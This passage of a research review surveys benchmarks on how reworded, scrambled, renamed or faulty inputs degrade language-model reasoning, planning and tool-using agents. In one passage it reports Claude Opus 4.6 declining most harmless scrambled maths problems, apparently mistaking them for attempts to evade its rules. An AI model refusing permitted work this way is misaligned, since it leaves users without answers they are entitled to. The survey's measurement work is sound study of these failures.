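Accuracy also falls when a small edit leaves a problem solvable but changes how to solve it. If the baker "sells all but 30 rolls" instead of selling 30, the answer is 30, but a model that multiplies and subtracts as before will get 18. Huang and colleagues (2025) made such edits to harder maths problems in *MATH-Perturb*. Accuracy fell by 16.49% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both early reasoning models. The researchers found that models applied methods they had learned without checking that the methods still fitted, and that showing them the original problem as a worked example made this worse.

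These changes alter the meaning of the problems, so part of the loss may come from the new problems being harder. Here the model overlooks a few words that matter, which is a different error from being distracted by an irrelevant sentence.

*GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that added irrelevant but plausible sentences to maths problems in Bangla. Ordinary models lost up to 41 points. Models specialized for reasoning lost 14 to 20, despite writing about five times as much text. All of them were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The paper's own benchmark applies eight kinds of change to Bangla problems. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reached 96.08% on the unaltered problems, but larger models held up better under the changes. Some of those changes add a calculation step or lengthen the numbers,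 so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily mean that a model is brittle.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golsefid contrasts the paraphrases and typos that people produce all the time with the ciphers and reversals of another 2026 benchmark, which tests whether models can still reason when the layout of a problem is very strange. The benchmark applies 13 transformations, each of which a program can reverse exactly, to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. Some reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. Others mix two problems word by word or letter by letter, and the model must solve only one. Several write the text into a grid, for instance along a "snake" that runs left to right on one line and right to left on the next. A few replace terms with others and define the replacements in the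 middle of the problem.

The prompt includes the rule that was used and an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. Each test therefore requires both decoding and maths, and a model can fail at either.

The benchmark tested eight models. GPT-5.4's score fell 7% on average across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 10%. Scores fell much more for open-weight models. Nemotron-7B, a small model from Nvidia, dropped about 55% and Qwen3-30B dropped 47%, although both did well on the original problems. On some transformations, open-weight models' scores fell to zero.

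The losses depended strongly on the transformation. Most models coped fairly well with replaced terms. Mixing problems letter by letter cut the accuracy of Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to zero, as did a cipher that writes the text in a zigzag. A plausible reason is that language models read text as tokens, which are chunks that often cover a whole word. Separating the letters breaks up the familiar tokens, so the model has to rebuild words from pieces it rarely sees. Direction also mattered. With the text in a horizontal snake, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the problems and Qwen3 16%. With a vertical snake, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%. The maths was identical, so the 33-point difference for Gemini must come from reading the grid.

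Some open-weight models kept generating output when they could not decode the text. On problems whose text was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced an average of 27,000 tokens and got none right. An agent that behaved like this would cost its operator a lot of money without producing correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7% on average, mainly because it refused to answer. It declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the benchmark's makers suspect that its safety training led it to mistake scrambled text for an attempt to get around its rules. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because attackers do hide forbidden requests in ciphers. A refusal is still a failure for a user with a harmless problem, but it is not evidence of poor reasoning.

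The gap between the leading commercial models and the open-weight ones is too large to be noise, but it is less clear what the gap measures. A model that can't read text laid out as a vertical snake may still reason well about problems it can read. To separate reading from reasoning, a tester could first score the recovered text, then look at the answers only where the recovery was correct.

### Several problems in one context

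A second experiment by the same researchers left the wording of the problems unchanged. They asked models to solve several unrelated maths problems in a single context and measured accuracy on the last one, which the earlier problems should not affect. Yet every open-weight model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when given that problem alone. To save money, they tested the commercial models only with one problem and with four.

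Here the model itself writes most of the irrelevant text. By the last problem, its context holds pages of calculations from earlier ones. The researchers call the effect attention dilution. When a language model writes a token, it computes a weight for each earlier token in the context, and they argue that old calculations take up weight that should go to the current problem. They suggest that models periodically summarize their results and discard the working.

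Agents build up this kind of context, so the finding is important if the explanation is right. But the experiment measured only accuracy, not attention, and other explanations also fit the results. A model may reason less about each problem when it has several to solve. Three of the open-weight models were also limited to 65,536 output tokens, so long solutions to the first problems could have left too little room for the last. A useful control would put the same amount of unrelated text before a single problem. If accuracy fell by as much, length would be the cause; otherwise, the model's own reasoning would be the more likely cause.

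### Does chain of thought only follow its training data?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose that a chain of thought reproduces reasoning patterns from the training data, which would explain brittleness in general. On this account, it works on problems that resemble the training data and increasingly fails as problems become less similar, even when the logic is no harder.

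Nobody outside the large companies knows exactly what their models were trained on, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on artificial problems they fully controlled. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Each problem gives a short string of letters and two operations, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer. One operation, F1, shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another, F2, moves the first letter to the end of the string. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the intermediate string is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

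Models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from their training, but only 0.01% of the time on a new combination of familiar operations. In one reported failure, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then wrote F2 as the next operation, although the problem specified F1, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

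The written steps could also be wrong when the answer was right. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order and tested on the other wrote the steps in the order they were trained on, so all of their answers were correct even though none of their reasoning matched the problem. Models trained on four-letter strings likewise tended to give four-letter answers for strings of three or five letters, and they failed on every one.

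Zhao and colleagues support their account with a mathematical bound:

*R*(test) ≤ *R̂*(train) + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

*R*(test) is the model's expected loss, or error, on test problems, and *R̂*(train) is its average loss on its *n* training examples. *B* is the largest possible loss on any problem. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 when the two distributions are the same to 1 when they have nothing in common. The bound is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and it gets weaker as Δ grows.

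This fits the account but lends it little support, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. The bound is an upper limit on the error, which allows a model to fail on unfamiliar problems but does not predict that it will. Because the loss can never exceed *B* anyway, the bound adds no information once Δ reaches one half. It is also not specific to chain of thought, since the same reasoning would apply to an image classifier. Finally, the derivation of the last term treats the model as fixed before the training examples were drawn, but training fits the model to those examples.

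In the experiment closest to a perturbation test, Zhao and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter problems until both scored 100%. They then added noise to the problems by inserting meaningless tokens, or by deleting or replacing existing ones. With 5% noise, Llama scored 32% and Qwen 10%. The scores fell to 18% and 5% with 10% noise, and to 1.1% and 0.2% with 30% noise.

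Many of the edits behind these figures change the task. Deleting a letter from APPL leaves a different string with a different answer, and replacing a letter with a meaningless token removes information that no reasoner could recover. In ordinary English, a reader can usually guess a misspelled word from the rest of the sentence. The fall towards zero is therefore not comparable to o4-mini's near-perfect score on maths problems with typos.

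Some of the failures on new operations were also unavoidable. In the hardest condition, a model trained only on F2 had to apply F1. Nothing in its training or in the problem explained what F1 does, so even a perfect reasoner would have failed. On the fair test, which used a new combination of familiar operations, Qwen3 14B still scored only 0.01% and Llama 3 8B only 8.52%.

### From small models to frontier models

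Zhao and colleagues argue that their findings extend to large models because they saw the same pattern at every size they trained and in two existing models, Llama and Qwen. The evidence from the existing models is weak because the researchers had further trained them on about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128 examples) of one narrow type of problem. A model trained so heavily on a single template may follow it rigidly even if it reasoned more flexibly before.

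Frontier models also learn from a very wide range of text, where paraphrases, typos and rambling word problems are common. On Zhao and colleagues' account, these should do little harm, and Golsefid's results for the stronger models are consistent with that. The account also fits the open-weight models' trouble with letters in a zigzag, which must be rare in any training data. In the miniature world, models quickly learned a missing combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Broad training could therefore make models much less brittle without giving them any general ability to reason about unfamiliar things.

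The results on scrambled competition problems are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. People rarely write maths problems in a snake pattern, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the horizontal snake problems after reading a short description of the rule. It seems to have turned the description into a procedure and followed it. The miniature models had no instructions in words to follow, because their problems contained only letters and symbols.

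A defender of this account could say that Gemini's training probably included plenty of puzzles, ciphers and grids, and that the snake was similar enough to those. That may be true, but a defender could say the same about any success while the training data are secret, so the account can't be proved wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data. A better test would use a large model with public training data and a layout that researchers had searched for in those data and not found.

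## Renaming the parts of a planning problem

Renaming the parts of a planning problem is a cleaner way to make a task unfamiliar than scrambling text, because the problem spells out every rule. In this method, called obfuscation, testers replace each meaningful name with an unrelated word or a random string and leave the structure unchanged. The renamed problem still contains everything a model needs to work from the rules, but few of the clues that would help a model relying on similar problems in its training data.

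### Three blocks and two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which a single hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-block problem in both plain and renamed form. At the start, block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. B and C are clear, meaning nothing is on top of them, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have B on A and A on C.

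The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. The preconditions for unstacking X from Y are that X is on Y, X is clear and the hand is empty. The action makes all three false, and its positive effects are that Y is clear and the hand holds X.

The renamed form, Mystery Blocksworld, comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "X is on Y" becomes "X craves Y", "clear" becomes "province", an empty hand becomes "harmony" and holding a block becomes "pain". To feast X from Y, the facts "X craves Y", "province X" and "harmony" must be true. The action makes those three facts false and makes "pain X" and "province Y" true.

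| Step | Plain plan | Renamed plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A | The hand holds A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C | A is on C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B | The hand holds B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A | B is on A, and A is on C |

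The plan carries over word for word, and this is true of any plan in any planning problem. Let a state *s* be the set of facts that are true. An action *a* is possible if its preconditions, pre(*a*), are all in *s*, and it produces the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) contains the facts it makes false and add(*a*) the facts it makes true. Let *f* be a renaming that never gives two things the same name. Then pre(*a*) is contained in *s* exactly when *f*(pre(*a*)) is contained in *f*(*s*), and

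*f*(*s*′) = (*f*(*s*) \ *f*(del(*a*))) ∪ *f*(add(*a*)).

Each step of the renamed plan is therefore possible whenever the corresponding original step is, and it leads to the renamed version of the state that the original step produces. The renamed plan's final state satisfies the renamed goal exactly when the original plan's final state satisfies the original goal.

A classical planner, a search program that an agent could call instead of planning by itself, doesn't use the meanings of names. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs were general.

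### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

*PlanBench* has about 26,250 prompts that test whether a model can write plans, check them, predict their results or revise them after an unexpected event. Researchers have mostly used its 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 was given one solved example and solved 206 of the problems with their original names (34.3%). It solved 26 with the misleading names of Mystery Blocksworld (4.3%) and 12 with random names (2%). Without the example, it solved 210 with the original names, 1 with misleading names and none with random names. Prompting it to write out the state before and after each action increased the number solved with misleading names to only 54.

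The plain prompts explain the rules in ordinary English, while the renamed ones list the facts that each action needs and changes, so part of the drop could come from the wording. But GPT-4's score also fell from 106 to 3 when it received the problems in PDDL, where only the names differed.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a full dictionary from the renamed terms back to the plain ones, and it still solved only 10% of the renamed problems. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems, so it apparently couldn't combine translation with planning.

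The same paper tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. The prompts for the random names used a different format, so the last two figures are not strictly comparable. None of the earlier models in the paper had reached 5% on the misleading names without a dictionary or written-out states. o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems with random names to be impossible, which it never did with plain names.

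Even with plain names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which each needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on a problem with plain names and 111 seconds on one with random names.

### New tasks and stronger models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. For the May 2026 version of the paper, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a set of rules that many tasks share. Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

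- Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies)
- Floortile (painting floor tiles)
- Miconic (running a lift)
- Rovers (directing planetary rovers)
- Sokoban (pushing boxes)
- Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts)
- Transport (delivering packages)

The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks have plans of more than 1,000 steps. The *PlanBench* problems need at most 16.

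Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL then checked each plan against the formal rules. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. They also ran three classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task. One, LAMA, is a common baseline, and the other two won tracks of the 2023 competition.

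| System | Plain tasks solved | Renamed tasks solved | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
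| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner on plain tasks and came within three tasks of it on renamed ones. It did especially well in domains where a plan repeats a short routine, such as making sandwiches. The planners kept a large lead in others, such as the rover tasks, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The planners also need only one processor core and usually a few seconds, so a model that matches them uses far more computing power.

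Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks after the renaming, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. With one attempt per task, the standard error of that drop would be about 3.5 points if the model's results on the two versions were unrelated. It is probably smaller, because the same tasks tend to be hard in both. In one domain, Transport, the model solved four more tasks after the renaming. Its overall drop is therefore only moderate evidence that names matter. But all six models that solved any plain tasks solved fewer renamed ones, and the drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are far too large to be noise.

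The losses also varied by domain. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3 on Blocksworld and from 10 to 0 on Sokoban, but only from 38 to 34 on Spanner. Perhaps names matter less when the plan is one short routine repeated many times.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues interpret this as extra reasoning to compensate for names that no longer carry meaning. Some of the increase may come from the names themselves, since a random string usually takes more tokens than a common word. Either way, a run that hits the limit fails because it runs out of tokens, so a higher limit might shrink the gap between the original and renamed tasks.

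Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text showed that it consistently recognized the renamed Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, for instance by noticing that something pushes things around a grid. It could then have drawn on what it had learned about those domains. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in these domains, from 104 to 97, and in the four it never recognized, from 141 to 134. This suggests that recognition doesn't explain its success.

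### Which names do the harm

Random strings are only one choice of new names, and how much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the names chosen. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, on four-block problems under 20 sets of names. It solved 96% of the problems in their original wording, but between 5% and 65% of the renamed ones, depending on the set.

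In two of the worst sets, the names fit together but misdescribed the actions. The model solved 5% of the problems when the four actions were called "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", and 7% when "release" meant picking a block up and "grasp" meant putting it down. Vague or mystical names did much less harm, with scores of up to 48%. The researchers conclude that names which fit together are harder for the model to ignore. That is plausible, although a set of cooking terms, which also fit together, scored 27%.

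The model scored 65% with random strings because it recognized Blocksworld behind them and translated the problem back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. It solved 29% with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", which are just as meaningless. GPT-4 and o1-preview had done worse with random strings than with misleading words, so no kind of name is the hardest for every model. A score on one renamed version is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on another.

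Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the numbers inside QwQ-32B that represent each action while the model reasons. At first these depended largely on the action's name. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of the same action under different names became more alike, possibly because they came to reflect what an action such as "attack" does in the problem more than what the word usually means. To test whether this change matters, the researchers averaged the later representations across names and inserted them early in new runs. Accuracy rose by less than two points on average. This is weak evidence that the change helps the model plan, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only looks up familiar words.

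Renaming only some of the parts also lowers performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and fact names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without long reasoning, solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the problems, respectively. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels mean little, but the overall fall is probably real. The model never refused, but failed by writing malformed actions or actions whose preconditions were false.

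Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to choose names that make other models fail. With these names, the success rate for writing a whole Blocksworld plan in one go fell from 89% to 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 92% to 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Random English words lowered the rates to 56% and 44%, so for o4-mini the chosen names were only slightly more harmful than random words.

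They then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names meant. In a task about walking to an object on a grid, it recovered most of the meanings, including those of names that had made it fail at planning, and it planned well once the names were replaced with its own translations. The model could work out the meanings from the prompt, but it often failed to do so while also planning. GPT-4 had failed even when given the dictionary.

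### From renaming to pattern matching

Many researchers took the early results as proof that language models do not plan. The argument's best-known defender is Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, who holds that these models do "approximate retrieval", which means rebuilding likely text word by word from what they have read. His group's papers make the same case, sometimes more cautiously. It has four premises:

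1. Renaming leaves the planning problem and its solutions unchanged.
2. Renaming makes retrieval less effective, because the problem no longer resembles the text that the model learned from.
3. A system that really plans works from the stated rules, so renaming should not affect its success.
4. Language models' success collapses under renaming.

The conclusion is that their success on plain problems came from matching patterns in text and not from planning.

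The first premise is a mathematical fact. The second is mostly right, but renaming does not fully prevent retrieval, since QwQ-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both recognized familiar domains behind random strings. A high score on renamed problems therefore does not prove that a model is planning either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the four domains it never recognized are better evidence, because it could not simply recall a known method for them.

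The third premise is the weakest. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reasoning "should be robust to name change". That is true for a program with unlimited memory and time, but a planner with limited capacity can lose accuracy just because the names make the rules harder to keep track of. People might too, but the study didn't test this. The researchers gave 50 people one plain Blocksworld problem each, and 39 solved it, but none had to plan with "feast", "craves" and "harmony". If people's scores also fell with those names, few would conclude that people can't plan. DeepSeek-R1's success with its own translations suggests that this kind of overload explains at least some of the failures.

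The fourth premise was true when Kambhampati and his colleagues wrote. GPT-4 lost nearly all of its successes when the parts were renamed, and retrieval was a reasonable explanation, especially after the dictionary failed to help. The premise is not true of the stronger models that followed. A model that solves 231 of 360 new tasks with random names, some of them with very long plans, is not depending on familiar words. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had already described o1 as an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever.

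### Names as legitimate information

One reply to the argument is that there is nothing wrong with using names. Corrêa and colleagues note that they provide useful context. In a complete PDDL problem they add no facts, because the preconditions and effects already define each action. But they can suggest which actions are worth trying first, and people choose the names in software for just that purpose. An agent that ignored them would throw away useful guidance. (When a model writes a planning program instead of a plan, though, meaningless names sometimes help.)

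The reply works less well when a name is wrong. Suppose the online shop had a tool called "check_refund" that, according to its description, pays the refund immediately. An agent that relied on the name would send money when it only meant to look something up. When the name and description conflict, the agent should follow the description, just as QwQ-32B should have followed the rule that "grasp" puts a block down.

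There is good evidence that meaningful names help models plan, including newer models, although the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro is small. The debate often confuses this with the claim that models cannot plan without meaningful names, which was nearly true of GPT-4 but is false of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, at least when the names are random. Misleading names are a harder test, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini still failed most small Blocksworld problems that used them. It is unclear how well the stronger models would handle misleading names, because Corrêa and colleagues used only random strings, and Obadinma and Zhu did not test Gemini or GPT-5.

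## Faults in instructions, tools and observations

A renamed planning problem still gives the model every rule in one prompt. An agent at work has to collect its information from several sources, and any of them may be incomplete, out of date or wrong. In the online shop, small faults might look like this:

| Input | Small fault | What a careful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | She wants to return "the bottle" but has ordered two | Ask which one |
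| Written procedures | The folder holds an old refund policy beside the current one | Check the dates |
| Context from earlier | A summary of yesterday's chat has the wrong order number | Compare it with her list of orders |
| Tool description | The text for the return tool omits a required field | Read the error message and add the field |
| Tool result | The order lookup gives a price of −$54.04 | Repeat the call |

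Most of these are fault perturbations.

### How researchers introduce the faults

Wang and colleagues disturbed users' messages and tool results. From logs of real conversations, they picked out five common kinds of fault on each side. A language model *G* then rewrote each message or result *x* according to a set of written instructions, θ. The researchers left the model's weights alone and revised only the instructions, looking for

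θ* = arg max *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), with *G*(*x*; θ) still solvable.

Here *A* is a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, and *L* measures how much its performance drops. Every model then received the most damaging instructions found this way, unchanged. o3 lost 19% of its score to tool faults on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. This was the smallest share of any model tested, even though the instructions were chosen for how much they hurt o3. The average score there fell by 34%, so faults that hurt one strong model evidently carry over to others.

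The tests covered a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench (airline and retail customer service) and in VitaBench (deliveries and in-store services), along with 500 questions that require searching for several facts. Each model attempted each task four times.

Xu and colleagues covered the inputs that this leaves out. They combined four inputs with three types of edit and applied all 12 combinations to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents (the banking, consulting and legal work) and 25 from Toolathlon (the everyday software). Each of ten recent models made 300 perturbed runs on each set, all in the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI.

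### Unclear, incomplete and badly formatted requests

In one example request from Wang and colleagues' paper, a passenger asks about her baggage allowance. In the contradictory version, she adds that it is either one suitcase or three. In the ambiguous version, she doesn't say that she is asking about a particular reservation.

The researchers' detailed results don't fully support their ranking, which treats contradictions as the most harmful fault in users' messages and ambiguity as fairly mild. On the retail tasks, ambiguity hurt all 17 listed model versions more than contradiction did. GPT-5.2's score, for example, fell from 73.2% to 55.2% with ambiguous requests and to 59.1% with contradictory ones.

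Ambiguity is hard to resolve without asking a question, and a missing detail is even harder. On Toolathlon, Xu and colleagues found that removing information from the request did far more harm than any of the other 11 combinations, at least for the five models with detailed results. When the removal makes the task impossible to finish directly, the agent is supposed to ask a simulated user, who then supplies the missing detail. The large loss may therefore come more from agents failing to ask than from poor planning.

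Requests can also contain everything the agent needs but in an inconvenient form. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) describes a test in which agents estimate what the ingredients of a chemical reaction cost per gram of product. An agent has to identify each chemical, look up suppliers' prices, choose packs of a suitable size and add up the total. The researchers changed the chemicals' names, expressed quantities differently, left out fields, or turned a tidy list into laboratory prose or a mixture of text and tables, sometimes with scanning errors such as "CH3l" for CH₃I.

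The format changes raised the abstention rate (the share of runs that ended without a usable number) by an average of 26.3 percentage points across five agents. No other single change raised it by more than 6 points.

| Model | Abstention, clean | Abstention, new format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 69.4% |
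| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 75.2% |

Only some of the runs labelled "abstention" were cautious decisions not to answer. Kimi K2.5 was the only model that mainly refused outright. DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly ran out of its 40 steps while still working on the task, and Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped without finishing.

This need not contradict Golsefid's finding that layout barely affects the stronger models on school maths problems, because a scanning error can damage the information itself. An agent that misreads one chemical may fail at every later step. People also found the new format harder. The share of their estimates within 10% of the right cost fell from 57.0% to 46.7%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's share fell from 37.0% to 22.2%, a considerably larger proportional drop.

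### Wrong procedures and misleading context

On the professional tasks in APEX-Agents, Xu and colleagues found that edits to the written procedures did the most damage. These edits might omit an approval step, leave an obsolete workflow beside the current one, or change "test before merge" to "merge before test". False procedures did slightly more harm than any other combination of fault type and edited material, but several others came close. Overall, added information did more damage than missing or false information, even though the agent still had everything it needed.

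Context from an earlier conversation can send an agent to the wrong evidence. In one legal task, the agent had to decide whether a client's profit forecast required an additional 8-K, a notice American companies file about important events. The researchers changed a plan in the earlier conversation to point to an internal policy note instead of past filings. The agent then read a draft memo from the lawyers but never opened the final version. It correctly worked out that the relevant rule covers only periods that have ended, but it deferred to the draft and wrongly concluded that the client had to file.

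In another run, the plan named the wrong document tool and a directory that didn't exist. It also told the agent to check the tools' real specifications, but the agent guessed at the format instead. Its first working call came at step 6, while the same call came at step 2 in the clean run.

Guessing of this kind costs money even when the agent eventually succeeds. For Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, perturbation raised the average token use of successful runs by 73% and cut the number of successes per million tokens by 44%. Median token use hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for most of the increase, and an operator who looked only at a typical run would miss it.

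### False tool descriptions

Before calling a tool, an agent usually knows only the tool's name, its description and the fields it accepts. Xu and colleagues looked more closely at how editing these affected Hunyuan-3-High.

| Edit | Number of edits | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Change the list of permitted options | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |
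| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |

One rewritten description falsely said that a file reader could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, but an agent that believed the description had no reason to try it on other types. By contrast, when a tool is missing, the agent finds out quickly and can look for another way.

That explanation makes sense, but it rests on very few runs. The drop of 21.1 points is a net loss of four successes in 19 runs, and the drop of 5.3 points is a net loss of one. The edits were also applied to different tasks. The comparison is a good reason to test false descriptions on more models, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much harm they do.

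*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents read tool descriptions and act on them. It replaced some of the tools that agents needed with similar tools for a different purpose, such as one that returns an order's status instead of a refund's. The replacements had accurate descriptions, and agents rarely called them. These tools made up at most 3% of the faulty tools that each of four models called. An agent that relies on descriptions will do badly when they are false.

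### Tool results compared with user messages

Averaged over all model versions, the scores in Wang and colleagues' main table only partly support their conclusion that faulty tool results do more harm than faulty user messages:

| Tasks | Clean | Faulty user messages | Faulty tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | not tested | 29% |

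On τ²-bench, tool faults lowered scores by almost three times as many points as user faults, but on VitaBench the two drops were nearly equal. There is also no common scale for comparing the size of a fault such as a vague question with that of a failed database call. Tool faults can clearly do great harm, but the evidence that they are generally worse than user faults comes mainly from one of the two benchmarks.

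The effect of a tool fault depends heavily on its type. The examples below show how a tool might respond to the passenger's question about her baggage. The scores are GPT-5.2's on the retail tasks.

| Fault | Example | Success on retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Economy class, one bag | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant detail | The right answer among time stamps and debugging data | 66.7% |
| Misleading remark | The right answer, with a note that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free | 54.5% |
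| False facts | First class, three bags | 49.9% |
| Missing data | One bag, but no cabin class | 40.8% |
| Failed call | An error message: service unavailable | 34.8% |

The pattern varies between domains. In the airline tasks, false facts hardly affected GPT-5.2 at all, and its score went from 79.2% to 78.7%.

Some of the detailed results are also suspicious. For all 16 models listed on the in-store tasks, the score with irrelevant tool output matches the clean score to the decimal. The same happens in the airline tasks when users' messages test the limits of the rules. Repeated runs of a language model would almost never produce so many exact matches, so either those faults never reached the agents or someone copied the clean scores. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the small differences.

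For most models, faults in the middle of a run did more damage than faults near the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious early on, makes firm decisions in the middle based on whatever it has just read, and has few choices left at the end. They also measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Faulty messages raised entropy at the first step, while faulty tool results raised it from the middle of the run onwards. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that it is only a correlation.

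### Errors that nobody announces

In those retail tasks, a tool call that failed openly did more harm than false facts. Results on two other benchmarks show the opposite, and the difference probably depends on whether the agent has an alternative.

Liu and colleagues built an artificial retail system with 1,665 tools and 327 tasks. The agent has to search for tools because there are too many to list in a prompt, and each task takes at least five tool calls. The researchers then replaced tools that the agent needed with faulty ones, always leaving at least one way to finish the task. A faulty tool might return an error message or fail silently, for instance by giving a refund's status as "tuna".

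GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when no tools were blocked in this way, about 30% when only one path was left, and 11.36% when that path was the longest one. The blocked tools do not explain the whole fall from 51.9% to 11.36%, because long sequences of calls were harder even when no tools were blocked.

When the same tools were blocked each time, every model compared had its lowest accuracy with silent failures. Agents passed the false value to a later tool after 42.2% of silent failures, and GPT-5.4 did so after 55.9%. Agents never passed an error message to a later tool, but they sometimes searched for the next tool as if the failed call had worked.

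When an agent in a failed run made a call that brought it no closer to a solution, it had usually already found a tool that would have helped (78.0% of cases when no tools were blocked, 71.1% when some were). It tended to pick a tool from its latest search instead.

Models also failed in different ways. When tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 gave up in 80.6% of its failed runs, although the prompt stated that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until the run ended in 85.1% of its failures. All of these failures score zero on accuracy, but a shop would rather have an agent that admits it is stuck than one that gives a customer false information.

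Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated silence from persistence. They used 400 tasks and nine models, and made a chosen tool fail either once or permanently, with or without an error message. An agent recovered if it repeated a call that had failed temporarily, switched to another route, or stopped when no route was left. With a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the average recovery rates were:

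| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong result | 28% | 18% |

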